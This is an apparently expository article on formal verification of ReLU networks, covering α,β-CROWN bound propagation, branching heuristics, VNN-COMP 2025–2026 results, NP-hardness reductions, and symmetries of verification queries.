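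α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, replaces most linear programs with bound propagation. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, one above and one below, and substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the inputs. The result is a single linear function of the inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute, because each input takes its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 for the toy network came from this kind of substitution and needed no solver.

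A case split adds a constraint such as z1 ≤ 0. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, plain bound propagation cannot make use of it, because it bounds each neuron independently. The β-CROWN method solves this with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split constraint. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on x1 in the case where both toy neurons are inactive. The box alone gives x1 ≤ 1. But z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 are both at most 0, so subtracting nonnegative multiples of them can only make an expression larger:

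x1 ≤ x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0, so x1 ≤ 0, which is the best possible bound.

Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve them with a few gradient steps and stop at any point without becoming unsound. It can adjust the slopes of the lower lines, called α, in the same way. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the best multipliers give the same bound as an exact linear program, so the search can still be complete.

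These calculations are mainly matrix multiplications, which a GPU can do for many subproblems at once. A bound after a few gradient steps may be looser than one from a linear program, so the verifier may need more splits, but each subproblem takes far less time. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks. In 2025 its developers added a method that removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they report that this reduced problem size and running time by over 50% in one application, verifying the stability of neural controllers.

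### Splitting the input region instead

A verifier can also divide the region X into smaller boxes instead of splitting on phases. In a smaller box, the limits l and u of each neuron are usually closer together. Some neurons become stable, and the triangles of the others shrink.

In the toy network, halving the range of x1 gives y ≤ 1.33 for x1 ≤ 0, which closes that half, and y ≤ 2.67 for x1 ≥ 0. Halving the x1 ≥ 0 half again gives bounds of 1.8 for x1 between 0 and 0.5 and 2.4 for x1 between 0.5 and 1. Both are below 2.5, so the tree has three leaves, as many as with neuron splits. A verifier that cut at x1 = 0.5 first would need only two leaves. Halving x2 first would be a poor choice because both halves would still have a bound of 2.67.

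Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of every input once gives 2^5 = 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, but 2^3072 for a small colour image with 3,072 input values. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both at once.

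Neuron splits must end because there are only n neurons to split, whereas input splits may continue forever. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x) for x between 0 and 1, and suppose the query is whether f(x) can be 0 or less. The only counterexample is x = 1/3. Repeated halving never produces 1/3 as an endpoint or midpoint, and bounds can never rule out the box that contains it. If the verifier instead splits on the first neuron, both cases are linear programs, and solving either one gives x = 1/3. A complete verifier that splits inputs therefore needs an exact method for the boxes that bounds cannot settle.

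### Why the choice of neuron changes the tree

Suppose the toy network also has a third input x3 between −1 and 1 and a neuron h3 = ReLU(x3), so that y = h1 + h2 + 0.1·h3. The maximum of y is now 2.1, and the query y ≥ 2.5 is still UNSAT. A verifier that splits h1 and then h2 gets the same three leaves as before. Their bounds are at most 2.1, so it never has to split h3.

If the solver splits h3 first, neither case closes, and it has to build the three-leaf tree twice. With ten such neurons, each with its own input and a weight of 0.01, splitting them first would produce 3 × 2^10 = 3,072 leaves instead of 3, even though the query and bounds are the same.

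*Learning to Split* illustrates the effect with the network f = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), in which x2 is never negative. If the first neuron is inactive, then x1 ≤ 0, which makes the second neuron inactive too, so f = 0 and the case needs no further split. If the second neuron is active, then x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0, so the first neuron is active too. The paper claims that a split on the second neuron never settles the first, but this is true only if the second neuron is inactive. Both orders leave three cases, so the example does not show a difference in the size of the full tree.

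Finding the best neuron to split on would require a lot of search, so verifiers rely on heuristics. Polarity favors neurons whose range is balanced around zero, so that neither phase covers almost the whole case. BaBSR estimates how much splitting on each neuron would improve the bound. Pseudo-impact, which is specific to the verifier Marabou, tracks how much previous splits on a neuron helped. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard choice in α,β-CROWN, uses BaBSR to pick a few candidates, tries a split on each, and keeps the best.

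Davis and colleagues extend this idea to two levels of trial splits, which they call lookahead. Because trial splits take a lot of computation, they use them only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice duplicates the most work. One of their scores is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of neurons that become stable in each branch. A split that stabilises 5 neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises 9 in one branch and 1 in the other scores about 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because the verifier has to finish both branches.

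The trial splits can also produce facts that hold for the whole subproblem. If a neuron's z is at least 0.1 in one branch and at least 0.2 in the other, it is at least 0.1 throughout the subproblem, so the neuron is active. The verifier can fix this phase without splitting on the neuron. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where tighter bounds on z can make later bounds looser. Across the two tools, lookahead solved up to 57% more instances.

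*Learning to Split* replaces the fixed rule with a neural network. The network receives the bounds and heuristic scores of the open neurons, along with search information such as the current depth, and chooses a neuron and the phase to try first. It first learns to imitate the existing heuristics, then trains by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out splits and receives a penalty for each. The penalty is the number of splits in the resulting subtree divided by the number in a full tree. With 10 open neurons, a full tree has 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 splits, so a choice that leads to 50 splits has a penalty of about 0.05.

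Swisa and Katz tested this in Marabou on ACAS Xu networks, allowing one hour per query on a single CPU. One set of queries tested four safety rules on all 45 networks, and the other had 3,000 local robustness queries on one network. They trained a separate heuristic for each set on about 5% of its queries, which took about two hours. Both trained heuristics solved more queries than Marabou's own heuristics and reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the set and the heuristic they were compared with. The gains were largest on hard queries.

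Even a reduction of 56.20% makes the search only about 2.3 times faster. In a full binary tree, this is equivalent to removing little more than one level, or splitting on about one fewer neuron. The true gain may be larger, since the averages count a timeout as one hour however long the query would have taken. The training and test queries came from the same networks, so the results are weak evidence of how the heuristic would perform on a new network.

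### What verifiers solved in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks, which once took Reluplex hours each, are now easy for the best verifiers. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds. PyRAT solved each of the first 45 in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, excluding startup time.

The competition's regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total. Most teams chose a machine with one Nvidia A10G GPU. The four leading tools were:

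| Tool | Solved | Share | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92.1% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79.4% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78.2% | 1,639 | 998 |

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the solver received no penalties for wrong answers. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, mostly on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where they reduced its score to zero. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished ahead of PyRAT.

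The year before, α,β-CROWN had solved 2,575 instances, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. These totals are not comparable with those of 2026, because the regular track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025. Individual benchmarks give a better comparison. The following shares are those of α,β-CROWN, and the time limits are those of 2026:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Seconds per instance | Solved 2025 | Solved 2026 |
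|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | 1,200 on average | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 100 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CORA (images) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 on average | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Traffic signs (binarized networks) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 | 95.6% | 80.0% |
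| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Certified training (images) | not listed | 360 on average | not held | 63.3% |

Only CIFAR-100 improved clearly. These benchmarks pick their images at random, which may explain part of that improvement and part of the drop for traffic signs. Every traffic-sign instance solved in either year was solved by finding a counterexample, so no tool has yet proved one of these properties in the competition.

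A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger of the two vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. Some of those instances allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves few neurons unstable. The transformers are small, but they contain nonlinear operations other than ReLU, and the designers of their benchmark removed every instance that a simple bound computation could prove.

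Two results that look much better than those of α,β-CROWN may be unreliable. The verifier ACT claimed to prove all 200 transformer instances in 2026, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim would be hard to detect, and ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. The verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, and NNV proved just 93 in 2026.

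The results also suggest how much case splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances (46%). It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Splitting therefore matters much more for proofs than for counterexamples, although α,β-CROWN also has tighter bounds.

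The certified-training benchmark includes hard cases by design. Its six networks come from training methods that aim to make robustness easier to prove. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The solver timed out on 2,994 queries (5%), and on 14.3% of those for one network. The benchmark consists of 60 of the 60,000 queries, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 unsolved.

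## What grows exponentially in the worst case

"Exponential blow-up" in verification can refer to growth in any of four quantities: the size of the formula that encodes a query, the number of activation patterns that occur, the length of a proof that a query is UNSAT, and the running time of the best possible algorithm. People easily confuse these, as the claim about 2^n CNF formulas shows, but a bound on one often implies nothing about the others.

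An exponentially long formula makes any solver slow, because the solver has to read it, but a short formula can still be hard to solve. A query with only a few activation patterns is easy because a verifier can check them all, but some queries with an enormous number of patterns need no case split at all. If a certain kind of proof must be long, every solver that relies on it is slow, though a solver that reasons differently may finish quickly. Only a lower bound on running time applies to every solver, and the lower bounds discussed here depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which says that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem.

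### Formula size

Some simple functions need exponentially long CNF formulas if the formulas may contain only the input variables. One example is majority, which is true if more than half of its n Boolean inputs are true. If n is odd, any CNF for majority over the input variables has at least C(n, (n+1)/2) clauses, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

To see this, take the inputs with exactly (n − 1)/2 true entries, one short of a majority. Majority is false on each of these inputs, so each must make some clause false. Suppose one clause were false on two of them, a and b. All literals of a false clause are false, so a and b agree on every variable in the clause. Build a third input by setting a variable to true if it is true in a or in b. The variables in the clause keep their values, so the clause is still false. But the third input has at least (n + 1)/2 true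 entries, so majority is true and every clause must be true, which is a contradiction. Each of the original inputs therefore needs its own clause. There are C(n, (n−1)/2) of these inputs, which equals C(n, (n+1)/2). For n = 11 it is 462.

Parity, which is true if an odd number of inputs are true, is worse. Suppose a clause leaves out some variable and is false on some input. Flipping that variable keeps the clause false but changes the parity, so the clause is false on an input where parity is true, which cannot happen. Every clause therefore contains all n variables and is false on only one input. Parity is false on 2^(n−1) inputs, so the formula needs 2^(n−1) clauses, or 1,024 for n = 11.

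Small networks compute both functions. If the inputs are 0 or 1 and s is their sum, two neurons are enough for majority and n neurons for parity:

majority = ReLU(s − (n−1)/2) − ReLU(s − (n+1)/2)
parity = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …, up to the term with s − (n − 1)

A network can thus be exponentially smaller than the shortest CNF over its inputs, but auxiliary variables remove this difference. For parity, let t2 be true if exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, let t3 be true if exactly one of t2 and x3 is true, and so on. Each definition takes four clauses, and one more clause requires the last variable to be true. That makes 4(n − 1) + 1 clauses, or 41 for n = 11. For majority, the sequential counters used for binarized networks also avoid exponential growth by using auxiliary variables.

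Encodings of ReLU networks include variables for the phases and values of the hidden neurons, so formula size does not limit verification.

### Counting the patterns that occur

A network with n neurons has 2^n conceivable activation patterns, but with few inputs most of them never occur. In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the points where a given neuron has z = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2 and a plane if d = 3. These hyperplanes cut the input space into regions, and the activation pattern is the same throughout each region.

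Let R(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can produce. The earlier hyperplanes cut a new one into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. Hence R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), which gives

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

Three lines in a plane, for example, make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, so one of the eight patterns is always missing. For 50 neurons the bound depends on the number of inputs as follows:

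| Inputs | Most patterns that 50 neurons can have |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10^10 |
| 50 or more | 2^50, about 1.1 × 10^15 |

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) turns this bound into a verifier. The algorithm lists the regions on which the network is affine and solves linear programs on each one. For a network with n neurons and d inputs, the worst-case running time grows like n^(d+2)/d! times the time for one linear program. This is polynomial in n but exponential in d, so the method is practical for controllers, which often have only a few inputs, but not for images with thousands of pixels.

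Their other polynomial case is the two-level lattice network, which computes N affine functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and then takes the maximum of these minima. The points where two of the affine functions are equal form at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, which divide the input space into regions. Within each region, the order of the N functions is fixed, which determines every minimum and the maximum, so the network is affine there. For fixed d, the number of regions is again polynomial in N.

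Within one region of the first layer, the second layer's z values are affine functions of the input, so they can cut that region into up to R(n, d) pieces. Each further layer can do the same to the regions before it. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which gives a bound of 2,369,936^6, or about 2 × 10^38 regions. This is far below 2^300 but still too many to enumerate.

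With enough layers, even a single input can produce exponentially many patterns. Let

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Applying T repeatedly gives a sawtooth whose number of teeth doubles each time. Fifty copies in a row have 100 neurons and 2^50 patterns.

A lattice network must contain every affine function that appears in its output, so a lattice version of this sawtooth needs 2^50 affine functions. The growth is then in the size of the network rather than in the number of patterns, as Ferlez and Shoukry also point out. Their theorems bound the running time in terms of the network's size, so they do not imply that a complicated function is easy to verify.

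The sawtooth also shows that a query can be easy even with many patterns. An example is the query of whether the output of the fifty copies can be 1.1 or more. If x lies between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation of the second neuron proves that T(x) does too. Applying this fact fifty times proves the query UNSAT without any splits.

Conversely, a query is always easy when there are few patterns. A verifier can go through the neurons layer by layer and keep a list of the partial patterns that some input produces. For each partial pattern, it solves two linear programs to check whether the next neuron can be active and whether it can be inactive. Every partial pattern on the list extends to at least one full pattern, so the list is never longer than the number of full patterns. With P full patterns and n neurons, the verifier solves at most 2nP linear programs to find them all.

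### The length of an UNSAT proof

When a solver reports UNSAT after a search, the closed cases form a proof, which can be exponentially long even for an easy query. One example uses k copies of the toy network h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), each with its own two inputs between −1 and 1. The output y is the sum of all 2k neurons, and the query is whether y can be 2k + 0.5 or more. It cannot, because the two neurons in each copy sum to at most 2, so y is at most 2k.

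Suppose the solver splits on neuron phases, computes the triangle relaxations from the input box, and closes a case when the resulting linear program has no solution. It then has to exclude all 3^k patterns in which every copy has at least one of its two neurons active.

Closing a case rules out at most one of these patterns. If the case's fixed phases allowed two, some copy would have at most one neuron with a fixed phase, and that phase would be active. The triangles let such a copy contribute 3, as in the search tree of the toy network. Each of the other copies can still contribute at least 2. The total can reach at least 2k + 1, so the linear program has a solution and the solver cannot close the case.

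Every proof of this kind therefore contains at least 3^k closed cases, where k is the number of copies. For 20 copies (40 neurons), that is about 3.5 billion. Conflict clauses do not help, because each must come from a case that the linear program rules out. Recomputing the triangles during the search reduces the number of cases by a factor of at most 27, because it has no effect while four or more copies are open.

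A different proof is short because it bounds each copy separately. Three cases are enough to prove that one copy contributes at most 2, so 3k cases cover all k copies, and adding the bounds gives 2k. For 20 copies, this takes 60 cases.

A tighter relaxation also works. The triangle is a single-neuron relaxation because it encloses each ReLU separately, while a multi-neuron relaxation encloses the joint values of several neurons. For one copy, the tightest multi-neuron relaxation is the smallest convex set containing every combination of x1, x2, h1 and h2 that the network can produce. A linear expression has the same maximum on this set as on those combinations, so the maximum of h1 + h2 is 2. A single linear program then proves the query UNSAT.

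Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, compare the number of subproblems that branch and bound needs to find a network's exact output range. With multi-neuron relaxations, branch and bound needs at most one subproblem per activation pattern that occurs. They also give an example where the strongest relaxation that treats one layer at a time takes exponentially less time than a common single-neuron method. Their claim that single-neuron relaxations always require listing all the patterns is too strong. For the network ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, two patterns occur, but the triangle relaxation gives the exact range from 0 to 1 without a split.

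Better relaxations cannot entirely replace splitting. Mao and colleagues proved that if a relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, its error can be arbitrarily large, even if it treats all neurons in those layers jointly. A relaxation of the whole network would be exact, but computing it is as hard as verifying the network.

Proof length depends on what counts as a proof. The pigeonhole formulas are the classic example of short formulas that need exponentially long proofs when a SAT solver uses ordinary clause learning. Some other kind of proof is short for every UNSAT query if and only if NP equals coNP, which is an open question, though most researchers expect that no such kind of proof exists. Every SAT query has a short proof, because an activation pattern is enough and one linear program can check it, but finding that pattern may still take a very long time.

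### From 3-SAT to a network

Reductions give evidence that no algorithm is fast on every query. A 3-SAT formula is a CNF formula with three literals in every clause, and deciding whether it has a solution is NP-complete. If an algorithm can quickly turn any such formula into a verification query with the same answer, a fast verifier could also be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version of the reduction with one real input z for each Boolean variable a, where z = 1 means true and z = 0 means false. Two neurons compute the value of each literal:

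value of a = 2·ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)
value of ¬a = 2·ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

The first value is 0 up to z = 1/2, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The second is its mirror image. For each clause, let s be the sum of its three literal values. Two neurons in the next layer compute min(s, 1) as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). The network outputs the sum of these minimums over all clauses.

On inputs that are all 0 or 1, a clause contributes 1 if it is true and 0 if false, so the output is the number of true clauses. With m clauses, the query is whether the output can reach m. If the formula has a solution, that solution is a counterexample.

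The reduction also has to rule out counterexamples with fractional inputs, which do not correspond to any assignment. Rounding every input above 1/2 to 1 and every other input to 0 produces an assignment. If a clause is false under this assignment, all three of its literal values were 0 before rounding, so it added nothing to the output. The original output is therefore at most the number of clauses that the assignment makes true. If that output reaches m, the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

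A simpler gadget that used z for a and 1 − z for ¬a would fail when every input is 1/2. Every literal would then have the value 1/2 and every clause would sum to 1.5, so the network would count all clauses as true, even for a formula with no solution.

The network for a 3-SAT formula with v variables and m clauses has v inputs and 4v + 2m + 1 neurons, so it is only a constant factor larger than the formula. The exponential time hypothesis assumes that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, and it implies the same for formulas in which m is proportional to v. If the hypothesis holds, the worst-case running time of verification is exponential in the number of neurons, which is a stronger conclusion than P ≠ NP allows.

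### One hidden layer and one output

This network has two hidden layers, and earlier proofs needed either many layers or many outputs. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proved hardness for one hidden layer and a single output. The reduction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. It is NP-complete to decide whether the vertices can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

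The network has one input per vertex and two neurons per edge:

f(x) = sum over all edges ij of w_ij·(ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i)) = sum of w_ij·|x_i − x_j|.

If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs divide the vertices into two groups, and f(x) is the total weight of the edges between them. For any other x, a threshold t divides the vertices into those with x_i above t and the rest. The edge ij connects the two groups when t is in an interval of length |x_i − x_j|, so f(x) is the integral over t of the total weight of the edges between the groups. If f(x) is positive, at least one threshold therefore gives a division with positive weight.

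Froese and colleagues conclude that verification is hard for every input set that contains a ball, however small. Halving x halves f(x), so if f is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin, and suitable biases can move the origin to the centre of any chosen region. A smaller δ in a robustness query usually makes more neurons stable, but in this construction every neuron has z = 0 at the centre of the region, so none becomes stable however small δ is.

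The reduction uses many inputs. This is unavoidable for a single hidden layer, because the method of Ferlez and Shoukry takes polynomial time when the number of inputs, d, is fixed. But the exponent of n in that running time grows with d. Froese and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could confine the exponential part to a factor that depends only on d.

### Narrow networks with a single input

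A small number of inputs no longer guarantees tractability when the network may be deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* studies networks with one input x between 0 and 1, any number of layers, and a fixed number of neurons per layer, called the width. The known results are:

| Width | x has only the base-4 digits 1 and 3 | Any x between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
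| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

At width 1, the network computes a function that only rises or only falls and has few linear pieces, so it is easy to check. At width 3, a single number can encode an assignment for a 3-SAT formula. The digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so the assignment (true, false, true) becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. The network reads the digits one at a time and tests the clauses in turn. The only two values it carries between steps are the number and a record of the clauses.

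The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between the numbers that start with 1, which are below 1/2, and those that start with 3, which are at least 3/4. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, and the gap gives that function room to change gradually. Binary digits would not work because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2.

If x can be any real number, it may lie in a gap, where the digit reader's output is meaningless. The proof for width 4 therefore adds a fractal gadget, a map that two neurons per layer can compute. For a formula with v variables, the map's value after v repetitions is zero only very close to the 2^v valid numbers. The fourth neuron carries this value to the end, so the network can reject invalid inputs.

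These proofs assume exact arithmetic. Each variable takes two bits of x, so a 32-bit floating-point input between 1/4 and 1 can encode only about 12 variables. A verifier could also test every possible value of such an input, since there are at most 2^32. The result is more relevant to deep networks with several inputs, since it shows that narrow layers alone do not make them easy to verify.

### Random noise in the weights

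The networks in these reductions have very regular weights, such as 1 and −1/2, which training is unlikely to produce exactly. Hard queries may therefore depend on exact coincidences, and a little noise might make them easy. Smoothed analysis can test this. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise changes its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. The simplex method, for example, is slow on some linear programs but fast on average after such noise is added.

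Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that verification has no such guarantee. The noise replaces every weight and bias q by

clip(2^−B · round(2^B · (q + σ·Z))).

For each q, Z is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the noise level. Rounding puts the result on a grid with spacing 2^−B, where B is the number of bits in the longest number in the query. The noise level satisfies 2^−B ≤ σ ≤ 1. Clipping replaces values below −2 with −2 and values above 2 with 2. Biases that were zero also receive noise. The noise adds no connections and does not change the input box or the output threshold.

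By the theorem, if randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems (NP ⊄ BPP), then no sound and complete verifier runs in expected time polynomial in the size of the network, B and 1/σ on every network the adversary can choose. This holds even for σ = 2^−11 (about 0.0005) and networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, original weights between −1 and 1, and at most three inputs per neuron.

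The proof uses four neurons per clause. A literal has the value x or 1 − x, and each of the three literals in a clause gets a neuron ReLU(literal − 1/2) with output weight 2/3. The fourth neuron is ReLU(average of the three literals − 1/3), with output weight −1. A clause contributes 1/3 to the output if at least one of its literals is true and 0 otherwise. If two literals are true, for example, the first three neurons contribute 2/3 and the fourth subtracts 1/3. Rounding a fractional input never lowers the output, so the maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

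A single false clause would change this maximum by only 1/3, which the noise in a large network could hide. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger hardness result. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all m clauses can be true at once from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of them false. The maxima for the two kinds of formula differ by at least m/30, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side.

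The noise also grows with m, but more slowly than the margin. The average size of Z is about 0.8, and the proof shows that the noise moves the output on average by at most about 0.8 × 2^−11 × 23m, or 0.009m. The probability that it changes the answer to the query is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem, with a small chance of error.

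The theorem concerns the worst network an adversary can choose, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. But the theorem does rule out the explanation that practical verifiers succeed because weights are never exactly regular. Any structure that makes real queries easier must come from something other than small noise.

Verification becomes even harder if an adversary controls the weights. Wurm asks whether some choice of weights within given ranges, combined with some input, leads to an unsafe output. This models attacks or radiation that flip bits in memory. Because the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, the constraints are nonlinear even when the activation pattern is fixed. Wurm proves that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.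 This holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time.

### The SAT ReLU benchmark

Some benchmarks test verification tools on networks built from SAT formulas. VNN-COMP 2026 included one called sat_relu, which Ladner and colleagues list among the benchmarks that the verifier ACT entered. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) includes 96 SAT ReLU networks as C programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks. The property holds for 48 of these networks, and the other 48 have a counterexample.

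The construction of each network determines the correct answer, which makes the benchmark a good test for false proofs.

Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on the whole collection. Unlike most neural network verifiers, these tools model the exact floating-point arithmetic of the code. On average they answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The averages cover nine kinds of task, including single activation functions, so they are weak evidence about SAT ReLU networks in particular. They also do not measure worst-case hardness, because the tools struggled even with parts of networks far simpler than an encoded SAT formula.

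## What counts as a symmetry of a verification query

In the toy network, a verifier can skip one of the four cases by reversing the sign of x2. This shortcut is sound because the reversal preserves the weights (up to the order of the neurons), the box of allowed inputs and the condition y ≥ 2.5. If it changed any of these, a result for one case might not hold for the other.

### The definition

Let layer i of a network have the weight matrix Wᵢ and the bias vector bᵢ, for i from 1 to L. A symmetry of a verification query consists of an invertible map g(x) = Ax + c on the inputs and a permutation matrix Pᵢ for each layer, which puts the entries of a vector in a different order. They have to meet four conditions:

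- g maps the input region X onto itself.
- W₁A = P₁W₁ and W₁c + b₁ = P₁b₁.
- WᵢPᵢ₋₁ = PᵢWᵢ and bᵢ = Pᵢbᵢ for every later layer i.
- P_L maps the set Y of violating outputs onto itself.

By the second condition, W₁g(x) + b₁ = P₁(W₁x + b₁), so the first layer computes the same numbers for g(x) as for x, in a different order. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so its outputs are reordered in the same way. The third condition carries the reordering through the remaining layers, which gives f(g(x)) = P_L f(x), so g(x) is a counterexample exactly when x is. The neuron phases at g(x) are also a reordering of those at x.

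Permutations are nearly the only symmetries possible in the hidden layers. Bökman and Kahl (2023) prove in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that an invertible matrix commutes with ReLU only if it is a permutation matrix with its 1s replaced by any positive numbers. The definition leaves out these positive factors because a verifier can remove them in advance. If one neuron has twice the incoming weights of its mirror image and half the outgoing weights, halving its incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights makes the two match.

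Other fields often start from a wider definition of symmetry. *On the Complexity of Breaking Symmetry* (2020) counts every reversible map that takes solutions to solutions. This definition would be useless for verification because an UNSAT query has no solutions, so every rearrangement of its inputs would count. A verifier would have to determine the answer before it could identify the symmetries. Even for linear programs with 0-1 variables, finding all permutations that take solutions to solutions is NP-hard, as Hojny (2024) notes in *Detecting and Handling Reflection Symmetries in Mixed-Integer (Nonlinear) Programming*. Solvers therefore look for permutations that preserve the formulation, meaning the table of coefficients. The four conditions similarly require a symmetry to preserve the network's weights.

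According to *Static Symmetry Breaking in Many-Sorted Finite Model Finding* (2020), every symmetry that preserves the constraints also preserves the solutions, but the converse can fail. The narrower definition, which requires preserving the constraints, can therefore miss some symmetries, but it lets anyone check a proposed symmetry by comparing a few matrices.

### Groups and orbits

The symmetries of a query form a group, which means that doing nothing is a symmetry, that two symmetries in a row make another, and that every symmetry has an inverse. Suppose one symmetry uses the permutations Pᵢ and another uses Qᵢ. Then

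WᵢPᵢ₋₁Qᵢ₋₁ = PᵢWᵢQᵢ₋₁ = PᵢQᵢWᵢ,

so their combination meets the third condition. Multiplying WᵢPᵢ₋₁ = PᵢWᵢ by the inverse permutations on both sides gives the same equation for the inverse. The other conditions work in the same way.

An orbit of activation patterns consists of one pattern and every pattern the symmetries map it to. Since every symmetry has an inverse, each pattern belongs to exactly one orbit. If one pattern in an orbit contains a counterexample, all of them do, so checking one pattern per orbit is enough in principle.

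A group of k symmetries maps each pattern to at most k patterns, so the 2^n patterns of n neurons form at least 2^n/k orbits. By Burnside's lemma, the exact number of orbits is the average number of patterns that a symmetry in the group leaves unchanged.

### The toy network and two ways to lose its symmetry

The first layer of the toy network has the weight rows (1, 1) for h1 and (1, −1) for h2. Negating x2 changes the sign of the second column, which gives (1, −1) and (1, 1). These are the same rows in the opposite order, so P₁ swaps h1 and h2. Both output weights are 1 and there are no biases, so the swap does not affect y. Negating x2 also leaves the box from −1 to 1 and the condition y ≥ 2.5 unchanged.

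The group has two elements, this reflection and the identity. The identity leaves all four patterns unchanged and the reflection leaves two, so there are (4 + 2)/2 = 3 orbits:

- both neurons active
- both neurons inactive
- one neuron active and the other inactive (two patterns)

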